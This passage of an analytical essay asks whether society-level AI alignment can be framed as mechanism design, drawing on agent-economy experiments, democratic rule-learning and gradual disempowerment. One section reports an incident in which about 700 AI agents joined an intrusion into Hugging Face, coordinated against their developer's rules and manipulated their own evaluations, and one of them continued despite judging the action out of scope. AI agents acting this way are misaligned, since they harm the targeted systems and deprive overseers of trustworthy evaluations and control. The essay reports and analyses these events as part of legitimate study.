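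Refusing to trade with selfish farms might protect the generous ones, but this protection can stop working. If every farm is generous, a farm loses nothing when it stops checking its partners. Once many farms have stopped checking, selfish farms can trade freely. Chassang therefore also considers norm enforcers, which refuse to trade with partners that do not share and with partners that do not check others in the same way.

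A small calculation shows why even this may fail. Let u be the share of selfish farms, and suppose norm enforcers give away half their beer and the two kinds never trade with each other. Then:

expansion of a norm enforcer = ½ × (1 − u)

expansion of a selfish farm = u

Norm enforcers grow faster only when selfish farms make up less than a third of the population. Selfish farms can therefore take over once random changes bring them to a third, while norm enforcers would need to reach two-thirds to take over again. If such changes are rare but never stop, a population of ten farms would, in the long run, consist entirely of norm enforcers only about 0.2 percent of the time.

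Chassang's remedy is a pragmatic enforcer, which shares and excludes others only when enough farms do the same, so it does not fall behind while it is in the minority. With suitable thresholds, the population would consist entirely of pragmatic enforcers at least half the time.

He tested all four constitutions with gpt-6-luna, an OpenAI model much newer than those in most of these experiments. He ran each constitution ten times, with 100 rounds per run.

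| Starting constitution | Beer given to humans | Share of all beer | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share half | 2,371 | 14% | 99% |
| Also refuse partners that don't share | 3,412 | 22% | 92% |
| Also refuse partners that don't check others | 3,472 | 27% | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcement | 4,334 | 33% | 77% |

Stricter enforcement kept the share higher but blocked so many trades that humans got hardly any more beer. Pragmatic enforcement gave them more, although with ten runs per constitution the difference is only borderline statistically significant. Sharing declined under all four constitutions, and under the first three it averaged about 6 percent in the last 20 rounds. Agents weakened the principle, attached conditions to it or replaced it with notes on which seeds grew best, but rarely abandoned it outright.

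The size of the decline partly reflects the design, because Chassang chose high rates of replacement and rewriting to save computing costs, but the cause is more general. In CoopEval, competition favoured cooperation because the agents that cooperated also received the benefits. On the farms, the humans who received the beer gave nothing back that would help a generous farm grow. A rule can therefore get agents to cooperate with one another and still leave people worse off. Enforcement by trading partners also works only if the partners can read one another's real principles and no farm can make beer alone.

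### An auction inside a team

Some markets have no conflict of this kind because one designer owns all the agents. Researchers at Harvard built Economy of Minds, a system in which agents bid to take the next step in solving a problem. Agents earn virtual money when their actions help and lose it when they don't, and those that keep losing may be removed (John, 2026, *Building an Economy of AI Minds*). A bid indicates how useful an agent expects to be.

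The system had 10 to 17 agents. On one set of maths problems, a team built on Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, answered 15.9 percent correctly at first and 57 percent after adapting through practice problems. A single agent using the same model answered 51.9 percent correctly, about five percentage points fewer, but the team may have used more computation. The researchers plan to compare teams and single models with equal computing budgets. Performance generally fell when they removed parts of the design such as the auction, so the rules seem to have helped, not just the number of agents.

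The agents in *Economy of Minds* (2026) all used the same fixed model and differed only in their written instructions, so they varied less than human traders would. An auction can choose the most suitable agent for a step, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks, and an error in the model may affect every bidder. The experiment shows that prices can organize work among agents with a common owner, but it does not test whether prices can restrain agents whose owners want different things.

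### Agents that were meant to work alone

About 700 OpenAI agents joined the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which took place outside any simulated market. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, so the assumption of limited coordination among participants failed. As Törnberg describes, the agents also developed shared objectives beyond their assigned tasks and organised efforts to manipulate their own evaluations.

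Chassang quotes the investigators' reports to show how such objectives can spread. One agent noted that the intrusion was outside the intended scope of its task, but decided to continue partly because others were taking part. Another called it unethical and declined. Later agents also adopted an earlier agent's mistaken belief about how their work would be scored. In the price experiments, agents coordinated by observing one another's actions. Here they also passed on goals and errors, so a designer could not assume that their preferences were fixed before they interacted.

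This was one incident, involving agents chosen for tests of hacking ability, so we can't infer from it how often ordinary agents would behave this way. But it does show a weakness in using test scores as reports of what each agent can do. Once the agents had pooled their discoveries, an agent's score no longer measured what it could have done alone.

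## Whether society-level alignment can be stated as a mechanism design problem

The experiments with AI agents mostly tested whether agents respond to rules. Society-level alignment requires more, because agents can follow every rule of a market and still leave people worse off. Anyone who wants to state it as a mechanism design problem has to accept five premises:

1. People can write the social goal as a rule or a set of conditions.
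2. Some body can set rules for all the agents that matter, and will keep to them.
3. The agents respond predictably to what that body controls.
4. The harmful effects pass through the mechanism.
5. People keep the standing that the mechanism takes for granted: their income, their votes and their power to refuse.

The first four adapt conditions that designers already relied on in markets for people. Designers rarely had to think about the fifth. For example, when New York changed how it assigned school places, nobody doubted that parents could still vote in the next city election.

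### Letting people vote on the goal

People disagree about what a society should aim for, and no theorem can settle the disagreement. One reply to this objection is to let people vote on the rule itself. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea with a game about sharing money.

Four people played ten rounds together. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received between 2 and 10 each. Players decided how many coins to put into a common fund, and the experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it among the players according to a rule. If the rule gives everyone an equal share, a player who puts in one coin gets back only 0.4 coins from it, so a selfish player puts in nothing.

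Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and puts in 5. Each poor player has 2 coins. Two of them put in 1, and the third puts in nothing. The fund grows from 7 coins to 11.2, and three familiar rules divide it as follows:

| Rule for dividing the fund | Rich player | Each poor contributor | Poor player who gave nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| In proportion to the coins given | 8.0 | 1.6 | 0 |
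| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins given | 3.7 | 3.7 | 0 |

Equal shares reward the player who gave nothing, and contributions fell over time when people played under that rule. The second rule encourages giving but preserves the gap between rich and poor. The third rewards equal sacrifice equally, but the rich player loses 1.3 coins here. In the experiment, rich players gave less under this rule when the others were poorer.

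Koster and colleagues used a program to search for a rule that people would like better. They recorded people playing and trained other programs to imitate how those people played and voted. The first program then learned by trial and error which rule won the most votes from the imitators. New groups of people played under the learned rule and a rival rule, then voted on which to use for a final set of rounds with real money at stake. The researchers added the new data and repeated the process.

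The learned rule won 66 percent of votes against equal shares, 61 percent against the second rule and 54.5 percent against the third. It resembled the third rule, except that it returned almost nothing to players who gave less than about half their coins. It also won 63 percent of votes against human referees, who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 per vote. But when starting wealth was most unequal, it won only 47 percent against the third rule, and that difference from an even split could be due to chance.

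This is good evidence that a program can find a popular rule for a small, well-defined problem. The vote was also unusually simple. Players compared only two rules, and the chance that each would be used equalled its share of the votes, so nobody could gain by voting for the rule they liked less. When a society chooses among several aims, people may gain by voting against their real preferences, and majority preferences may be inconsistent. Suppose Ana's order of preference is jobs, low prices, privacy; Ben's is low prices, privacy, jobs; and Carla's is privacy, jobs, low prices. Two of the three prefer jobs to low prices, two prefer low prices to privacy, and two prefer privacy to jobs, so whichever aim they adopt, a majority would prefer another.

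Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) review later work on such methods in *Deep mechanism design*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, where much of the reviewed work was done. In one project, researchers started from random rules and improved them using only players' votes. After about seven cycles, they had a rule that was more popular than strong rivals designed by people. With this method, researchers don't need to suggest good rules, but they still have to decide whose votes to collect and how to combine them. A simple majority can override a minority with a legitimate claim. Participants who know that their choices will train the rule may also try to sway it. Voting alone leaves out deliberation and representative leaders, which are a large part of democracy.

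Writing the goal as a formula avoids a vote but can produce surprising results. In the AI Economist project, a program set taxes in a simulated economy to maximise total income multiplied by a measure of equality. It set tax rates above 50 percent at every income level and as high as 80 percent for people on lower incomes, which few voters would accept.

A better reply is that the goal doesn't have to rank every possible society. School districts used only a few conditions, such as the absence of justified envy, and left the priorities to lawmakers. People could likewise require that every agent have an owner who can be sued, and keep a procedure for changing the requirements. Koster and colleagues reject "AI government" and would have elected representatives put policies into practice. In this weaker form premise 1 is plausible even for a whole society, but people would then have to set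 most of the goal through ordinary politics.

### Rule-makers that are also players

In the theory of Bergemann and colleagues, a single designer stands outside the game and commits to a reward schedule. But the bodies that could set rules for AI agents are mostly governments and developers, which compete with one another.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting pressure. A country that keeps people in charge of its defence, economy and regulation may fall behind one that hands more of this work to AI. Limits on AI usually require giving up something of value, and the more a country gives up, the stronger the incentive to evade them. If only some countries accept limits, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least influence. Developers are in a similar position, since they write rules for their own agents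 while lobbying over the rules that governments write for developers.

Platforms and regulators have some authority, but an agent's owner can leave. In the earlier penalty example, a platform that catches one breach in four needs a fine above 40. If trading on this platform is worth only 20 more to the owner than trading on the next best one, the owner will leave rather than pay the fine. The platform could require a deposit, but a competitor might attract sellers by requiring none. A national regulator can impose larger penalties, because a firm that leaves the country loses all its customers there. But the regulator has little power over agents that operate from abroad and never needed its permission.

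Countries can acquire more authority by acting together. Chassang compares trading partners that exclude selfish agents to climate clubs, in which countries make access to trade depend on keeping an agreement. Suppose a country gains 10 from lax AI rules and loses 3 for every club member that stops trading with it. The club needs at least four members to deter that country, because losing trade with three would take away only 9. The first members are hard to recruit because they must give up the gains from lax rules before the club is large enough to influence anyone else.

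Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects AI to spread at different speeds under different political regimes. He cites the alliance between technology companies and government in the United States and heavy state spending on AI in China, both partly for military purposes. Rivalry between the two countries makes a single authority over all agents unlikely, so Premise 2 is much more plausible for a bounded setting, such as one company's agents or one platform's sellers, than for the world economy.

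### Agents that keep learning

In experiments, AI agents have responded to contracts and fines, but also to meaningless information about how similar they were to their partners. A designer can test for such quirks, but it is harder to predict what agents will do once they have adapted to new rules.

Tacchetti and colleagues warn that if the designer adjusts a rule about as fast as agents learn, the rule will always suit the agents' past behavior. A program trained to imitate participants can also miss a sudden change in the group. For example, few people want a telephone until enough others have one, and then almost everyone wants one. A program trained on records from the early years would not predict that jump in demand.

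How well a mechanism works also depends on how its designer models the participants. Koster and colleagues trained a second version of their rule on simulated players that maximised their own earnings. When players had unequal wealth, this version paid the fund mainly to the three poor players, who had enough votes to win any election. Real people disliked it, and the fund shrank because the rich player soon stopped contributing. Across all conditions, 57 percent of participants preferred the version trained on records of real people.

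Bergemann and colleagues reply that a designer needs to predict an agent's choices but doesn't need to understand how the agent makes them. An auctioneer can raise money without knowing how the human brain works. They also expect commercial pressure to make AI systems more consistent, because inconsistent ones are less useful. Designers can also change a rule slowly while testing it on many fresh groups that learn quickly. This method has already produced a sharing rule that worked on new groups of people.

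Premise 3 therefore has to be checked for each problem. The checks are most useful where agents face the same kind of choice repeatedly and mistakes do little harm, and least useful for rare decisions, such as whether to join other agents in an attack.

### Harm by other routes

A mechanism can reward or punish only what someone observes and records. Törnberg notes that in human organisations informal habits develop alongside the formal rules, and practice can diverge from those rules. If agents deal with each other through such habits, an auction can run perfectly while the decisions that affect people happen outside it.

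Economists usually respond by extending the mechanism. If the computers that run the agents use up a town's water, the town can charge for the water. This works when someone can measure the harm and trace it to a cause. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring, among other things, AI's share of national income, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much of the most popular content they produce. A government could learn from such figures that people are losing influence, but not which agent to charge.

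Culture is the hardest case. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, habits and styles as variants that compete to spread. Until now every variant needed human hosts, so a practice that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. AI systems may be able to create and pass on culture without people, which would remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody and occasionally hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users shared their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the stories entered the training text for later models. Systems from other companies would then act like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The character did little harm, but nobody had sold or ordered it, so there was no transaction to regulate.

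Culture also changes what people want, which undermines the measure designers use to judge outcomes. Suppose a woman values an evening with friends at 10 and an evening with an AI companion at 6. After a year with the companion, she values them at 5 and 8. A mechanism that follows her reported preferences would send her to her friends at first and to the companion a year later. This change is a loss by her old preferences but not by her new ones, and the mechanism has no way to choose which preferences to judge it by.

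*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, connects this kind of change to the economy. It uses the term situational disempowerment for cases such as acting on a distorted picture of reality or on values that are not truly one's own. If people working with AI in this condition still outperform people working without it, competition will favour them, and a growing share of important work will move further from what people value.

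Governments do protect people from some influences of this sort, for example by limiting tobacco advertising, so Premise 4 can hold in part even for culture. But a government that decides which cultural influences are acceptable gains power over the opinions of the people who are supposed to hold it to account.

### Why institutions have served people

Premise 5 is the one that the gradual disempowerment argument attacks most directly. Gradual disempowerment means that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state little by little, without any sudden takeover by AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue for its possibility in roughly four steps:

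1. Institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy.
2. Institutions also serve people because they cannot function without them. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
3. If AI does this work better or more cheaply, competition pushes firms and states to use it, and they lose the second reason to serve people.
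4. The deliberate means of control weaken too. A strike has little force if machines can do the work, and people without wages have less to spend.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of national income, and pay for work has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. Firms that want to make money therefore have to employ people and sell them things they want. States that needed educated workers and motivated armies had good reason to build schools and extend rights, and even dictators have depended on guards who might refuse an order.

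The argument applies even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks, because institutions could still come to depend less on people. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the extreme one, people can no longer afford necessities such as land and energy because AI-run businesses outbid them.

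Their main historical evidence comes from rentier states, which live largely on oil or other resource income and depend less on taxing their citizens. Such states can often keep power by paying off important groups, such as the military and wealthy families. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes taxing AI use based on how much text models process, draws the same comparison. It goes too far in claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, since both governments have spent heavily on their citizens. The comparison better supports a narrower claim, that a government which does not need its citizens' taxes has less reason to give them a say, even if they live comfortably.

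*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay responding to the paper, questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. It argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an AI system that shared their goals might give them more effective control over their lives. It also offers a personal estimate that these risks are about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. More persuasively, it argues that people can delegate decisions without losing control of their lives, as a patient does when she lets a good surgeon decide how to operate. But the patient can change surgeons, and the disempowerment argument is about whether people would keep that kind of power.

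Jedlička objects that the argument leaves out conflict. The argument includes feedback that makes matters worse, such as companies using their profits to lobby for weaker rules, but almost none that would slow the process down. Past societies noticed what new technologies were doing to them, argued about it and organised. People also respond to what they believe is coming, so powerful AI could cause upheaval before it arrives.

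This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would proceed smoothly, but it does not show that opponents would win. Strikes, boycotts and refusals to serve are effective because someone needs what people are withholding. If the argument for disempowerment is right, that need will fade, so resistance has its best chance early, while firms and governments still depend on people's work. No society has yet run without human labour, so neither side has data that could settle the matter.

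### An efficient auction that fails people

Suppose a household and an AI-run firm both want a plot of land. The household would build a home there, and the firm would add one more data centre to the many it owns. Assume the household would benefit much more from getting the land than anyone would if the firm got it. But the household can pay at most 40, and the firm will pay up to 60.

The seller holds a second-price auction. The firm and the household both bid honestly, so the firm wins and pays 40. The auction meets its efficiency criterion because the land goes to the bidder willing to pay most. The result is also Pareto efficient, because the household cannot offer enough to make the firm give up the land.

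In this example, the firm behaves properly and the seller is honest, but the auction measures benefit by willingness to pay, which depends on income. When bidders have similar incomes, the difference between willingness to pay and actual benefit may be small. If income moves from people to AI-run firms, the two differ more often.

A simple model shows how often. Many plots come up for sale, and each attracts one household and one firm. If people receive 40 percent of all income, the household's bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 40 and the firm's anywhere between 0 and 60. For other shares, the two ranges change in the same way. The firm then wins this often:

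| People's share of income | Plots that go to firms |
|---|---|
| 60% | 33% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 20% | 88% |
| 10% | 94% |

In every row, the auction is strategy-proof and gives each plot to the higher bidder, so an official who checked only those two properties would see no difference between the first row and the last.

### Designing ownership and votes

Defenders of mechanism design can answer that a society doesn't have to take income and ownership as given, because it can choose their initial distribution by law. Suppose the household already owns the plot. It could not have paid more than 40 for it, but it may refuse to sell for less than 90 because it would lose its home. The firm offers at most 60, so the household stays. This outcome is also Pareto efficient, so efficiency alone doesn't determine who should have the land.

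It could also tax firms and pay the money to people. If the household received another 25 that it was willing to spend on land, it could bid 65 and win. *How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests how a government might collect such a tax. AI agents would act through companies called A-corps, which would have human owners and hold their own assets. The government could tax those assets and pay the money mainly to people who have lost their jobs to automation.

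Voting offers another kind of protection, because each person keeps one vote even if their wages fall. Residents could vote to reserve the land for housing, however much firms would pay for it. They could also bar AI-run firms from owning land or funding political campaigns.

This is the best reply to the objection against premise 5, and it shows that the land example is no argument against mechanism design itself. But someone has to enforce the new rights. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution shifts the burden from the economy to the state. A government that once depended on citizens' taxes would now supply their income, which would shift power from citizens to the government. Elections might continue while officials relied on AI systems to draft, interpret and carry out the laws. The mechanism that protects people's standing would then depend on a government that no longer had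 much need to protect it.

A designer cannot escape this by adding another mechanism, for the same reason that Hurwicz could not end his chain of guardians by adding another guardian. At some point people must have enough power of their own to make the rules hold, so timing matters. The token-tax paper argues that governments should pass such taxes before they lose the incentive to do so, and the same reasoning applies to limits on what AI-run firms may own. Laws passed early can still be repealed, but a large group that already receives a dividend or owns land has a reason to defend it and some means of doing so.

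In Chassang's simulated farms, competition eroded sharing with people, which shows what can happen without such protection. But his model includes no human control, so it describes a world where premise 5 has already failed and gives no evidence that the premise will fail.

### Which problems fit the premises

The five premises hold for some practical problems and fail for others. The table below gives rough judgements, with one column per premise, in order.

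| Problem | Goal can be written | One authority | Predictable response | Harm inside the mechanism | People's standing secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing computing power within one organisation | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Agent identity | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Agent marketplaces | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Political influence | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
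| Cultural change | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |

A company that divides computing time among its own agents comes closest to the school and kidney systems. It knows what it wants done, controls access to the machines and bears most of the cost of a bad allocation. It can also test a rule many times before relying on it. Even so, it can only partly predict how its agents will respond. OpenAI owned all the agents that intruded on Hugging Face, yet they communicated in violation of its rules. The answers also change if a whole society has to share computing power, because computers compete with people for land and electricity, as in the auction above.

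Agent identity is a good candidate because the goal is modest. It requires only that someone be answerable for every agent. Agents can be copied, replaced and run under changing names, so Törnberg would hold identifiable people or organisations responsible and keep records of what each agent did and which model it used. Penalties would then fall on owners who mind losing money, which makes the response easier to predict. *How to Count AIs* adds that if an agent pursues goals of its own, a human owner has no reason to let it spend the company's assets on them. The authority wouldn't cover every operator, because some will work from countries that keep no register. A register also makes it easier to sue the owner after a harmful act, but doesn't help anyone detect the act. Identity rules would still make other mechanisms safer, since they limit false-name bidding and let a platform keep out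 an agent it has suspended.

Agent marketplaces satisfy the premises less well. A platform can aim for low prices and honest descriptions, and it can exclude sellers. But pricing agents can keep prices high without any agreement, and owners who dislike a penalty can move elsewhere. Some losses fall on people who never use the platform, such as workers whose jobs disappear. Demand in the market also depends on what buyers can pay, so the market serves people less well as their share of income falls. Good rules can make the market fairer to those who trade in it, but protecting everyone else requires taxes and labour law.

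Political influence breaks premise 2. Lawmakers can limit lobbying and campaign spending, but they are also the people firms want to influence. *How to Count AIs* relies on taxes to deal with inequality and concedes that other kinds of disempowerment need political remedies. Designers can help with parts of the problem, such as voting rules or disclosure of who pays for an agent that lobbies officials, but they cannot make the body that adopts the rules independent.

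With cultural change, even the goal is undefined, because culture shapes the preferences that would define it. Platforms can alter what their agents produce by changing what they reward, and people can still withhold their attention. A regulator could use these incentives in narrow cases, such as companion programs that discourage users from seeing friends, but they don't provide a rule for deciding which beliefs and attachments a society should have in thirty years.
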